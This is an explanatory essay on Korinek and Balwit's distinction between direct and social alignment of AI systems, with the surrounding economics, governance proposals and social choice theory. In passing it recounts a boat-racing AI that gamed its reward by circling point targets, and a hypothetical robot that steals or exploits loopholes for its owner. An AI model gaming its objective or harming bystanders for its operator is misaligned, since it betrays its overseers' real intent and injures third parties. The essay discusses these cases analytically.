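# Direct and social alignment: Korinek and Balwit on whose goals an AI system serves

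## Before 2022: earlier definitions of alignment and the Facebook Files report

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) gave the names direct alignment and social alignment to two standards for judging the goals of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects others. "Operator" covers whoever creates, runs and controls the system. A system is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Anton Korinek is an economist at the University of Virginia and the Brookings Institution; Avital Balwit was then at Oxford.

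The two kinds of failure need different remedies. A hiring program that doesn't do what its owner wants needs better engineering, and the owner will want to pay for it. A program that does what its owner wants but harms other people gives the owner no reason to change it, so somebody else has to act, through a law, a tax or public pressure.

### Alignment, delegation and externalities

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. A minor example is a navigation program that is asked for the shortest route and sends the driver down a farm track, because it minimises distance while the driver also cares about the car. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a much-cited laboratory case in which the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game. The system learned to spin around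 the targets that gave points and never finished the course.

Economists had long studied a related problem that arises whenever one person, the agent, carries out a task on behalf of another, the principal. For example, a taxi owner cannot watch a hired driver work. A driver on a fixed wage gains nothing from an extra fare, so he may work less. If he instead rents the cab for a flat 80 dollars a day and keeps every fare, he has reason to work as hard as the fares justify. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the general result that selling the whole project to the agent for a lump sum aligns the two parties, provided that the agent is indifferent to risk and can afford the price. Usually some condition like these fails, and the best available contract is a compromise.

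An externality is an effect on people who have neither agreed to it nor been compensated for it. The taxi driver creates one when he speeds through side streets to fit in more fares, even if he and the owner agree completely. The residents bear the risk but have no part in the contract.

The flat fee works because the driver wants money. A worker already has goals when hired, so the employer has to influence the worker with pay, promotion or the threat of dismissal. An AI developer tries to choose the system's goals. Korinek and Balwit call the question of how to set goals "in some sense more fundamental" than the economist's usual one, though they also think the contrast can be overdrawn, since parents and military leaders spend much effort instilling goals in people, and programmers often have to work around old code that they cannot rewrite.

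Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, had made the same comparison four years earlier. They warned that a developer and a system share a goal only in principle. The system optimizes a reward function, which assigns a numerical score to each action in each situation, and no developer can foresee every situation. Once the system is running, any gap between those scores and the developer's true aim puts the system in conflict with the developer, much as if the system had interests of its own.

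It is doubtful how much of the economics applies to AI. In principal-agent models, the principal nearly always knows every action open to the agent, reasons at least as well as the agent, and can enforce the contract. But in accounts of AI catastrophe, the operator often overlooks some disastrous way of reaching the goal. A model in which the principal knows every possible action cannot show how likely that oversight is. The standard model also has only two parties, so it leaves out the residents of the side streets.

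### Aligned with whom? Answers before 2022

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the narrowest answer. Under his 2018 definition, which Korinek and Balwit quote, alignment requires only that a system try to do what its operator wants, even if that would harm other people. Christiano kept the definition narrow to separate the task of making a system try to help from the task of working out what is right, because he expected the two to need different techniques. Even so, he did not always keep to one principal. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he began with an AI that does what "you" want, moved within a few sentences to what "we" want, and gave as his example of failure a system that pursues paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

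In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In his simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he believes it holds a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in Yudkowsky's sense Fred wants box B. The AI would correct everyone's wishes in this way and act where the corrected wishes agree. A strong, settled preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about.

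This scheme gives the operator no special say. Yudkowsky thought the hardest part of the work was designing a goal system that would not wipe out humanity by default, rather than choosing the goal. He warned that without a technical solution, the designer's intentions would not affect the outcome. That remains the best reason for addressing direct alignment first, because a society gains little from agreeing on a good goal if it cannot make a system follow any goal.

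In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described the danger as that of giving machines objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own". Korinek and Balwit object that "our" might mean all of humanity or some smaller group, and they make the same complaint about definitions by the writer Brian Christian and the researcher Evan Hubinger. They read Russell's sentence correctly, but he discusses the question at length elsewhere in the book, in passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in his review, *Russell's Human Compatible* (2020). Russell imagines a robot, Robbie, that serves only its owner, Harriet. If Harriet cares nothing for others, Robbie may steal for her. Even if the law somehow stops outright crime, Robbie will jump queues and exploit every loophole, in ways that are legal but become intolerable on a large scale. Russell concludes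 that Robbie must also give weight to other people's preferences, but this creates a commercial problem, because nobody would buy a perfectly impartial robot.

Hanson disagreed, arguing that if almost everyone owns such a robot, the other robots will watch for cheating, and society will have no more of a problem with clever machine servants than with clever human ones. His reply is good for cases where a victim can notice the wrong and object to it, such as theft or queue-jumping. It is weaker when the harm is spread across millions of people, because none of them loses enough to have a robot pursue the culprit.

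The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch argued that giving everyone a loyal AI system would not be enough. *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) assessed fields of research by how much they might help humanity survive AI. In the discussion that followed, a reader took him to conclude that "social AI alignment" should be the main focus, and doubted it. Critch defended the priority, arguing that strengthening each person with a system aligned to that person does not automatically make society healthier and may speed up a destructive competition. He wanted systems built to fit into society, by which he meant that outsiders could see how they work and tell that they were beneficial and fair. Korinek and Balwit do not cite the exchange, and the similarity between "social AI alignment" and their term "social alignment" is probably a coincidence.

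By then Critch had worked out a fuller scheme with David Krueger in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). It sorts cases by the number of people who delegate a task and the number of AI systems that receive it, from "single/single" to "multi/multi". Critch and Krueger observe that most technical safety research had dealt with one person and one system, and argue that this case will not last. Once a powerful system works, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators will also have reason to sell copies, while rivals will try to reproduce it. Progress on the simple case could therefore do harm if companies release many individually obedient systems before anyone understands how they interact. Critch and Krueger cite as a precedent the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which they attribute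 to the trading algorithms of competing firms. They also set out the hopeful view that people will coordinate by ordinary political means, as governments did when they banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They avoid "alignment" as their organising term because, they argue, its meaning becomes much less clear with several stakeholders.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, raises the question of "what—or whose—values" at the start of *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He compares six things with which a system might align: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, or values. He discusses most of them in terms of one person and one machine, but the effects on other people repeatedly complicate the analysis. A fully informed and rational person may still want to hurt someone, and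 theft may well be in the thief's interest. Gabriel ends up favouring moral principles as the target, then asks who has the right to choose them when reasonable people disagree. He looks for a fair procedure because he does not expect agreement on a single true morality.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield came closest to the economics of the 2022 paper. They call an AI misaligned when its reward function differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", including the designer, the user and others its behaviour affects. They describe combining these people's preferences as the basic alignment problem of welfare economics, the study of which outcomes are good for society as a whole. They also note that individual preferences alone do not produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so someone must make a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and some people will disagree with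 the result.

Korinek and Balwit claim that the alignment literature had "not sufficiently recognized" the distinction between direct and social alignment. This is fair to the one-line definitions they quote but too strong for the literature as a whole. They cite Gabriel, but not Critch and Krueger or Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who had each raised much of the problem.

Critch and Krueger count the people who delegate to a system, so a system with one owner remains "single/single" however many other people it harms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield put the designer and the bystander into one group, so "misaligned" covers both a system that fails its designer and one that serves its designer while harming a bystander. Korinek and Balwit instead distinguished the operator from everyone else, and used the concept of an externality to do so.

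### The Facebook Files and the AI Control Council

Korinek had already made this distinction in the Brookings report *Why we need a new agency to regulate advanced artificial intelligence*, published on 8 December 2021. There he used the word "control" where the later paper uses "alignment". Direct control is the technical problem of making a system do what the company operating it wants. Social control is the governance problem that remains when the company succeeds. It involves ensuring that the company's objectives are consistent with society's, so that the company does not impose externalities on everyone else.

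Korinek's material came from the Facebook Files, a series of articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published in September 2021 with the help of the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, used a recommendation model to predict which posts each user of Facebook and Instagram was most likely to engage with, and to decide which ones to show them. Korinek said the model had about 12 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and called it the largest such network in the world at the time. A system that optimises one objective very well will sacrifice whatever its makers left out of that objective. Korinek compared the company to King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that this included his food and his daughter.

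Korinek's main Facebook example of a direct failure is the vaccine campaign. In March 2021 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, set out to promote COVID-19 vaccination on Facebook, but the platform became a source of rampant misinformation about vaccination. Zuckerberg could not get his own system to do what he wanted. Korinek groups this case with a résumé-screening program at Amazon that was biased against women and a Microsoft chatbot that soon began posting offensive messages.

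He treats most of the other revelations as failures of social control. The ranking system succeeded at raising engagement, and the company put engagement and the resulting profit and market share ahead of the common good. According to Haugen, internal research had linked Instagram to serious increases in mental health problems related to body image among teenage girls, and the company did not respond adequately.

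Some cases are harder to classify. In 2018 Facebook tried to increase "meaningful social interaction" and ended up promoting outrage. This was a failure of direct alignment if the company sincerely wanted better conversations, but it became a failure of social alignment if the company discovered the outrage and kept the change because engagement rose. Even in the vaccine case, the company wanted both vaccination and engagement, and its system delivered engagement. The classification depends on what the operator wanted and how much, which outsiders seldom know without leaked documents.

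Korinek found two faults in existing regulation: it left gaps, and it relied too much on correction after the event. If a social network helps to incite a deadly riot, a later change to its ranking system does not bring back the dead. He therefore proposed a new federal agency, the AI Control Council, on the model of the bodies that the United States created for aviation and nuclear power. One of its tasks would be to direct resources to research on direct control. Such research benefits everyone, and private companies, which hold most of the computing power and employ most of the researchers, have too little incentive to pay for it. To deal with social control, the Council would have four powers:

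1. It would monitor AI development and decide which systems fall under its oversight, using criteria such as the size of the network, the computing power employed and the number of people reached.
2. It would require impact assessments, define what companies must report, and carry out its own audits and experiments. A social network might have to report on its users' mental health, and the makers of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, on whether someone could use it to design a pathogen.
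3. Where an assessment revealed risks or abuses, it would impose remedies and enforce them.
4. It would publish the lessons, so that consumers, workers, investors and other developers could act on them.

The second and third powers matter most, and they depend on a judgement that Korinek leaves open. An audit can measure how much a ranking system raises engagement and how much it worsens teenagers' mental health, but it cannot determine how to weigh one against the other. The report contains no procedure for the Council to decide this.

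Under Korinek's proposal, the Council would only advise in fields that an agency already regulates, so accidents involving self-driving cars would stay with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. It would step in when AI had effects that no agency covers, such as the influence of recommendation models on mental health, or effects that cut across several fields. As an example of a cross-field effect, Korinek imagines a social network that shows gloomy posts to stockbrokers, depresses the market through their mood and profits from the fall. If the rules on market manipulation did not cover this, the Council would investigate it with the Securities and Exchange Commission. He also expects good regulation to help the industry by making the rules predictable and keeping competitors from undercutting one another on safety.

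## May 2022: the distinction and the three steps of direct alignment

Korinek and Balwit posted *Aligned with Whom?* on the online research archive arXiv on 9 May 2022. The Centre for Economic Policy Research in London published it two days later, and the National Bureau of Economic Research and Brookings also issued it as a working paper that month. The paper is a 23-page conceptual essay with two diagrams and no experiments or data. Its examples are short invented stories that illustrate the terms but don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

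Korinek and Balwit wrote the essay for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* (2022), which Oxford University Press put online chapter by chapter from 2022, ahead of the printed book. Korinek was one of the seven editors, and the publisher lists the essay as chapter 3 of 49. The complete book launched only in April 2024, according to Purdue's *Virtual Book Launch* (2024), so the essay is sometimes dated 2024.

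Korinek and Balwit describe a directly aligned system as "pursuing goals consistent with the goals of its operator" and a socially aligned one as "pursuing goals that are consistent with the broader goals of society".

A program that sends out fraudulent emails is, if it works, directly aligned with the fraudster and socially misaligned. If a fault makes it send every message to the fraudster's own address, it no longer serves him or harms anyone else. Whether it has then become socially aligned depends on whether one judges it by its goal, which is still fraud, or by its actions. Korinek and Balwit define both direct and social alignment in terms of goals. But they add that the agent's actions are what ultimately matter to a principal, so they need an account of how goals and actions are connected.

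### From the operator's wishes to the system's actions

Korinek and Balwit call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees a woman walking towards a crossing does better to assume that she wants to cross than to calculate where her legs will take her. Companies and governments are also agents in this sense. It is useful to treat a robot as an agent while it is running, but as a lump of metal when scrapping it. A goal is a summary that helps an observer predict behaviour, and having one doesn't require consciousness or moral responsibility.

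Delegating to an agent is useful when the agent has more skill, knowledge or time than the principal. To use these advantages, the agent needs some freedom to decide for itself. Korinek and Balwit credit this point to the sociologist Max Weber and think that principal-agent economics tends to neglect it. The same freedom allows a misaligned agent to do harm. A principal could remove this danger by dictating every move, but she would then gain little by delegating.

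The principal begins with actions that she would like the agent to take. Three things have to go right before the agent takes them:

1. **Identifying the goal.** She works out which goal would lead to those actions.
2. **Conveying the goal.** She transmits it correctly to the agent.
3. **Translating the goal into actions.** The agent does what the goal requires.

If all three steps go perfectly, there is no direct alignment problem. Social alignment involves the same steps, but the goal to identify must reflect the wishes of everyone the system affects rather than those of a single operator.

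The scheme moves from actions to goals and back because Korinek and Balwit hold that an observer can infer either from the other. Someone who knows exactly what an agent wants and what situation it is in can predict what it will do, unless it values two options equally.

They accept that this is too simple for people, who pursue several values at once and keep changing the balance between them. Such a person's behaviour may not fit any utility function, which is a rule that gives every option a number so that the person always picks the one with the highest number. Suppose a man chooses Italian food over Thai, Thai over Indian, and Indian over Italian. Italian would need a higher number than Thai, Thai than Indian, and Indian than Italian, which is impossible. A machine that watched him order dinner would therefore find no consistent goal to learn.

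Even a perfectly consistent person's choices may reveal too little about her preferences. A woman who always orders Italian shows that she likes it best, but not whether she prefers Thai or Indian, which her assistant will need to know if the Italian restaurant is closed. Mistakes also mislead an observer, since someone who boards the wrong train did not want to go where it took her. These problems limit inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's objective from her behaviour. Korinek and Balwit mention this technique as a way to identify and convey a goal at the same time.

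### Mark, Tim and Ted

Korinek and Balwit give an example for each step. In the example for identifying the goal, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise user engagement on a social network, and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarization. They argue that he chose too narrow a goal, because he also cared about polarization but built the system to maximise only engagement. People weigh such aims against each other without noticing, which makes it easy to leave one out.

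In the example about conveying the goal, Tim is getting ready for a party at 11 p.m. and tells his AI assistant to "call Jon". He wants his brother, who is listed in his contacts as "Jonathan", but the assistant calls his boss and wakes him up. A human assistant would have known not to call a work contact at that hour. Tim is an odd choice of principal, since he neither created the assistant nor runs it, but he clearly knew what he wanted and failed to convey it.

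This example predates current language models. In 2022, Korinek and Balwit thought AI systems would probably be unable to resolve ambiguities by common sense. A current assistant can take the hour and the contact list into account, or ask Tim which Jon he means. The change appears in Korinek's 2026 slides, *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, which sort AI systems by how much they decide. With an algorithmic trading system, a human sets the objective and the system chooses how to meet it. At the next stage, where Korinek puts frontier systems, the AI interprets or sets the objective. Conveying a goal then depends partly on the system's guess about what the user meant, and the user may learn of a bad guess only after the system has acted on it.

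Ted's example is about translating the goal into actions. He develops a program to screen résumés and leaves race out of the training data because he wants the program to be free of racial bias. The program relies on names, addresses and schools instead, and reproduces the bias in the old hiring decisions.

Suppose, for example, that two equally qualified racial groups, X and Y, apply for jobs from two districts. The north has 300 applicants from group X and 100 from group Y, while the south has 100 from X and 300 from Y. In the past, recruiters hired half of the X applicants and a tenth of the Y applicants, wherever they lived. They therefore hired 160 of the 400 northerners (40 per cent) and 80 of the 400 southerners (20 per cent). A program that knows only the district will score northerners at 40 and southerners at 20. Because three quarters of group X live in the north and three quarters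 of group Y live in the south, X applicants will average 35 and Y applicants 25. Leaving out race reduces the gap from 40 points to 10, but the gap will widen again if names and schools let the program tell the groups apart more reliably.

Korinek and Balwit call this a failure of implementation, but it could equally be a failure to convey the goal. The program's task was to imitate past recruiters without access to one column of the data, and it did that well. The task did not require it to treat the groups equally. To fix a faulty implementation, Ted would look for an error in the program, but here he has to decide what he means by an unbiased decision and build that into the training or the tests. Korinek and Balwit themselves warn that the steps "cannot be cleanly separated from each other".

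Direct alignment is a broader standard than Christiano's intent alignment because it includes implementation. Intent alignment requires only that the system try to do what its operator wants, so an assistant that tries to call the right Jon but calls the wrong one can count as aligned under Christiano's definition but not under Korinek and Balwit's. In a footnote, they acknowledge the narrower view, on which a system that crashes while trying to achieve the goal has perhaps not suffered an alignment failure. Their broader standard suits an operator, who loses out in either case. It is less useful to a safety researcher because it puts an ordinary bug in the same category as a system that works against its operator, and the second is much harder to detect by testing.

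### When only the operator's attitude differs

In the remaining example, Mark builds the same model for the same purpose, finds that it leads to stark increases in polarization, and does not change course. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of social alignment, because the system achieved the goal he gave it but imposed large externalities on society.

Both stories about Mark involve the same system and the same harm. The failure is direct if he is dismayed by the harm and social if he carries on. Facebook's promotion of "meaningful social interaction" in 2018 was hard to classify because the system and the harm alone did not show which kind of failure it was.

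A system can be both directly and socially misaligned, which removes part of the puzzle. Social alignment depends on the welfare of everyone affected, and Mark's dismay does not help the people his model has polarized. By Korinek and Balwit's definitions, the system is therefore socially misaligned in both stories, and Mark's attitude determines only whether it is also directly misaligned. Ted's program also fits both labels. The paper introduces it as a direct failure, but later lists unfair discrimination against job applicants among the externalities and, in its conclusion, counts biased decision systems as failures of social alignment.

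This helps a regulator, because she can establish a social failure from the model's effects without knowing how Mark feels about them. But she can't easily tell whether he needs technical help or a reason to act. Asking him wouldn't help, because if regulators went easier on accidental harm, every operator would claim to be dismayed, and some would avoid finding out what their systems were doing.

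What Mark does next is better evidence, though still weak. Suppose that fixing the model would cost him 10 million dollars a year in lost advertising, and that the polarization does 50 million dollars' worth of harm to other people. If he would give up 12 million to avoid that harm, he fixes the model. He leaves it alone if he would give up nothing, but also if he would give up 3 million, in which case his dismay is real. His inaction shows only that avoiding the harm is worth less than 10 million to him.

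The 3-million-dollar Mark also shows a gap in the example. He is dismayed, but given the cost of the fix, he prefers the model as it is. If that fix is his only alternative, the system is doing what he wants on balance, and it is hard to see how it has failed him. A direct failure therefore requires the operator to be dismayed enough that he would have chosen a different system.

Now suppose the law charged Mark for the full $50 million of harm. He would fix the model whichever of these attitudes he held, and the regulator would not need to know which. The harm would be difficult to quantify, however, because polarization has no market price.

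Two of Korinek and Balwit's proposals also work without knowledge of motives. They suggest impact assessments partly because an operator may not know about the harm his system does and may have little incentive to look for it. After an assessment, Mark can no longer plead ignorance. They also favour rules that apply to the AI system itself, such as requiring it to be unbiased, because these would restrain an unscrupulous company and help a well-meaning beginner like Ted.

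Korinek has since used a biased screening program to make the opposite point. One of his 2026 slides summarises *Aligned with Whom?* with two examples, a screening algorithm that "maximizes screening efficiency but encodes bias" and a recommendation engine that polarizes its users. Korinek marks both as directly aligned and socially misaligned. The slides carry the title of a panel on AI and decision-making that the National Association for Business Economics held in Philadelphia on 3 January, and the Allied Social Science Associations programme (ASSA, 2026) lists him as a panelist.

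Strictly, this is consistent with the 2022 essay, because the operator has changed. Ted wanted to avoid bias, whereas the operator on the slide apparently wants only efficient screening. Most real employers want both to fill posts quickly and to stay within discrimination law, and a biased program doesn't meet the second goal. Calling the program directly aligned assumes that the employer cares only about the quantity it maximises. Mark made the same mistake when he gave his model the single goal of engagement.

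The slide lists "better engineering" as the remedy for direct failures and "better institutions" as the remedy for social ones. But even an employer who never meant to discriminate may not pay for better engineering, because he may never learn that his hiring program is biased. The applicants it wrongly rejects never join the firm, so the firm's records of recruits' performance will not include them.

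## May 2022: social alignment, disagreement and the policy proposals

An operator usually has some idea of what he wants from an AI system. A society is harder to consult, because its members want different things. Korinek and Balwit therefore start from a simplified case, which they call ideal social alignment. It rests on two assumptions:

1. Society has complete and well-defined preferences. Given any two options that matter for the AI system, it prefers one or finds them equally good.
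2. Society itself creates, operates and fully controls the system.

Under these assumptions, society is the operator, so social alignment becomes a case of direct alignment. The engineering problems remain, but the operator and everyone else are no longer in conflict.

A private operator could achieve the same result if he were a perfect altruist who carried out society's preferences. But Korinek and Balwit warn that if he misjudges what society wants, or if society changes its mind, he becomes a dictator, and nobody can correct him without a democratic process.

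In the ideal case, society could choose using a social welfare function, which scores each possible outcome by how good it is for society as a whole. A utilitarian function adds up everyone's well-being with equal weight. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, counts only the well-being of the worst-off person. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 2 units of well-being, and another gives them 5 and 4. The utilitarian function ranks the first policy higher because its total is 12 rather than 9, while the Rawlsian function ranks the second higher because the worse-off person has 4 rather than 2.

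Korinek and Balwit expect welfare functions to appeal to AI developers, who already train systems to maximise a number. They warn that a bad function will do harm even if the intentions behind it are good. The usual functions also depend only on outcomes, so they can leave out duties that many people think hold whatever the result, such as a duty not to deceive.

### A worked example: tax, ban or no rule

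Social alignment requires an operator to give harmful externalities their proper weight, but not to eliminate all of them. Korinek and Balwit think that many forms of mass surveillance may be too harmful to allow at all, but that a system which creates great value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having.

They give no numbers, so this example is invented. A company that runs an AI system at intensity x gains 10x − x²/2 dollars, so each extra unit of intensity is worth less to it than the one before. Other people lose 4x dollars. The example assumes that a dollar is worth the same to everyone, so total welfare is the company's gain minus the others' loss.

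After x units, an extra unit is worth 10 − x dollars to the company. Left alone, the company continues until that value reaches zero, at x = 10. Each extra unit also causes 4 dollars of harm, so the best stopping point for society is x = 6, where the unit's value to the company equals the harm.

| Case | Intensity | Company's gain before tax | Others' loss | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 10 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
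| Tax of 4 per unit | 6 | 42 | 24 | 18 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clumsier system, no rule | 5 | 37.5 | 20 | 17.5 |

With a tax of 4 per unit, the company chooses x = 6 out of self-interest. To set the tax, the regulator has to know the harm per unit but not the company's profits. The tax raises 24 dollars, exactly what the others lose, so the government can compensate them in full. Without compensation, a Rawlsian might prefer the ban, since any use of the system would hurt the others, who may already be the worst off.

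The clumsier system is less directly aligned because it stops at 5 when the company wants 10. Repairing it would earn the company another 12.5 dollars but cost everyone else another 20, so without the tax, better direct alignment would lower total welfare by 7.5. If the tax were already in force, the company would run the repaired system at 6, and the repair would raise total welfare by 0.5. If the system instead overshot to 12, total welfare would be zero, and repairing it would help even without the tax.

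A tax equal to the harm is correct only if the company receives all the benefit. Suppose customers gain 3 dollars per unit beyond what they pay. The intensity that maximizes total welfare is then 9. With no tax, the company still chooses 10 and total welfare is 40. The tax of 4 reduces intensity to 6 and welfare to 36.

In *Price of Intelligence* (2025), Lehr and Restrepo make a related argument about AI that replaces workers. A company with a monopoly on such a system keeps its price high and sells less than would be efficient. The high price already shields workers at customers' expense, and a tax would restrict supply further. Using American data, they imagined an AI that could do each of 525 jobs at half the cost of human labour. For every job, the gain from wider access far outweighed the distributional concerns. They make a possible exception for the very short run, when workers have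 not had time to adjust, and they find that concerns about workers count for more when AI suppliers compete. Restrepo sits on an economic advisory council of the AI company Anthropic.

### Why society lacks complete preferences

The example assumed that everyone's gains and losses could be added up in dollars. Without such a common measure, society has to combine people's rankings, and the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 how this can fail. Suppose one voter ranks three policies A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences form a cycle, like those of the man choosing between Italian, Thai and Indian food, even though each voter's preferences are consistent.

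The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. In the form given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), he asked for a procedure that meets five conditions:

- It works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, society does too.
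- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose strict preferences society always shares.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

Arrow's theorem applies only to procedures that use rankings alone. It does not cover utilitarian and Rawlsian functions, because they compare one person's well-being with another's, which Arrow thought made no sense. Korinek and Balwit object in a footnote that adding up utilities may lead to an outcome that is worse for some people and better for none. This cannot happen in a fixed population, because the alternative would have a higher total and would therefore be chosen. The practical problem is that there is no agreed way to measure utilities.

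Majority voting also avoids circles on some questions. Suppose voters are deciding how many days a company may keep its users' data, and each voter likes a limit less the further it is from her favourite in either direction. With an odd number of voters, majority voting then produces a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. Society can therefore have complete preferences even when people disagree sharply, provided they disagree along a single dimension.

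### Falling back on what nearly everyone accepts

For the general case, Korinek and Balwit propose a partial ordering, a ranking that settles some comparisons and leaves others open. People may agree that A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. To settle more comparisons, society can accept near-universal agreement instead of requiring unanimity. In their examples, nearly everyone agrees that it is good to save lives and to refrain from discriminating against minorities. An AI system is socially aligned if its choices fit the partial ordering, and misaligned if they contradict it.

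Near-universal agreement doesn't guarantee a consistent ordering. Suppose that ten people vote and that nine votes count as agreement. Eight rank the options A, B, C, one ranks them C, A, B, and one ranks them B, C, A. Nine prefer A to B, and nine prefer B to C, so both preferences count as agreed. A consistent ordering would also have to place A above C, but only eight people prefer A to C. If a system has to choose between A and C, it may therefore choose C without contradicting anything society has agreed on. If B is also available, choosing C would violate an agreed preference, because nine people prefer B to C.

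One could repair this by inferring that A beats C, but the same inference leads to contradiction in longer chains. Suppose ten people rank ten options, each starting one place further along the same list and returning to the top at the end. Nine of them prefer the first option to the second, nine prefer the second to the third, and so on down the list. The inference would therefore rank the first option above the tenth, but nine people prefer the tenth to the first.

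Requiring unanimity removes the inconsistency but gives every person a veto. Weymark (1984) showed in *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* that this difficulty is general. He allowed society to leave some pairs unranked but kept Arrow's other conditions. Under those conditions, there is always a group that decides how society ranks a pair when all its members agree, and the pair is left unranked when they disagree. If everyone is to count equally, that group has to be the whole population. A nine-vote rule avoids the vetoes only by giving up consistency.

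These examples depend on people disagreeing in particular patterns, and such circles may be rare on a question like whether to save lives. A more common problem is that nearly everyone may agree on something very bad for a few. Suppose a system gives nine people a benefit worth 1 dollar each and costs the tenth 20 dollars. If the nine vote for their own benefit, the system fits the partial ordering, although total welfare falls by 11 dollars. The tenth person's loss counts under Korinek and Balwit's original definition of social alignment, but under the partial ordering it counts only if the others care about it.

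Rights are one way to protect such a person. Korinek and Balwit describe rights as an expression of partial social preferences, because rights guarantee certain things and leave other choices open. They cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives people a right to have personal data erased. But if rights are based only on what nearly everyone accepts, they no longer protect the tenth person once the other nine change their minds. A right meant to hold against the majority needs another justification, such as the moral principles Gabriel considered.

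When society hasn't agreed on a ranking, people may still agree to let operators decide, as they do with the design of most new products. On other questions, any choice the system makes will be contentious. Korinek and Balwit leave it to governance to resolve these conflicts and establish norms.

### Groups, countries and the world

The answer also depends on which society is meant. Korinek and Balwit distinguish three levels. At the group level, a university's system might violate the university's norms. The country level matters most for law, since most regulation is national. At the world level, they look for aims that almost all of humanity shares, and suggest avoiding human extinction, keeping people involved in the gravest decisions about using autonomous weapons, and not replacing all human labour without providing for the people who earned their living from it. Alignment at the country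 level is not enough, because a weapons system could serve its own country's agreed aims and still endanger everyone else.

Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less. This must be true if everyone has to agree, because a new member can add an objection but cannot remove one. If only nine in ten have to agree, it is just a tendency, because one objector blocks agreement in a group of five but not in a group of twenty.

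Social alignment can differ between levels, as when one company improves its AI system and takes customers from a competitor. The system serves the company's workers, shareholders and suppliers, so it is socially aligned at the level of that company. It harms the competitor, but Korinek and Balwit call it aligned at the level of society because society accepts competition that obeys the law and benefits consumers.

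This limits their formula that social alignment means internalising externalities. A company that treated every sale taken from a rival as a harm would hardly compete. Society has to decide which losses an operator must count, because they can't be determined from the concept of an externality alone.

### Are falling wages inefficient or only unfair?

Workers can lose from AI much as the rival company does, through a change in market prices. If a system replaces many workers, demand for labour falls and so do wages. Economists call this a pecuniary externality. If a worker's pay falls by 10,000 dollars a year, employers or customers gain that 10,000 dollars. The total is unchanged, so on this simple view the problem is how income is distributed. Korinek and Balwit include falling wages among the externalities of AI, and they suggest taxing excessive automation to make the distribution of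 income fairer.

Costinot and Werning (2019) also focus on the distribution of income. In their model, new technology is always desirable, even though the government has only limited taxes to help those who lose from it. The right tax on a new technology in the model depends on whose incomes the technology raises or lowers.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, argue that compensating workers who lose from a new technology is also a matter of efficiency. They imagine people buying insurance before knowing whether they will be workers or innovators. With perfect insurance, the winners from a new technology would automatically pay the losers, and everyone would gain from progress. Workers can't buy this insurance, so a government that compensates them brings the economy closer to what an ideal market would have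 produced.

There are good reasons why the insurance does not exist. It is hard to write a contract about a technology nobody has invented, innovators know more than workers about what is coming, and an innovator whose insurance contract gave all his gains to others would have little reason to work. Taxing innovators heavily to pay compensation would also weaken their incentive to work, so the argument supports some compensation, but not necessarily as much as the ideal insurance would pay.

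Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find a different inefficiency, caused by lost sales. A company that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker then spends less at every company in the industry. In their illustration, AI does a task for 30 per cent of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and displaced workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income from elsewhere. For every 100 dollars of wages, automation therefore saves the company 70 dollars, but workers lose 70 dollars of income and the industry loses half of that, 35 dollars, in sales. With very many companies, each bears almost none of the 35 dollars, so they all automate twice as much as would maximise their combined profits.

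Owners lose as well as workers, so this is more than a transfer between them. A universal basic income would support the workers but leave each company's incentive to automate unchanged. In the model, only a tax on automation fully corrects that incentive. A monopolist would not over-automate, because it would bear the whole loss of sales. The figures are illustrative and don't show how large the effect is in any real industry.

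The dispute affects the choice of remedy. A government can let automation proceed and compensate the workers if the problem is distribution or missing insurance, but it has a reason to slow automation if companies automate too much even for their own good. In *Steering Technological Progress*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2026) argue that guiding innovation towards technology that helps workers brings larger benefits where social safety nets are inefficient. They add that once labour has lost enough of its value, these benefits decline and the best policy shifts towards redistribution.

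### The policy tools

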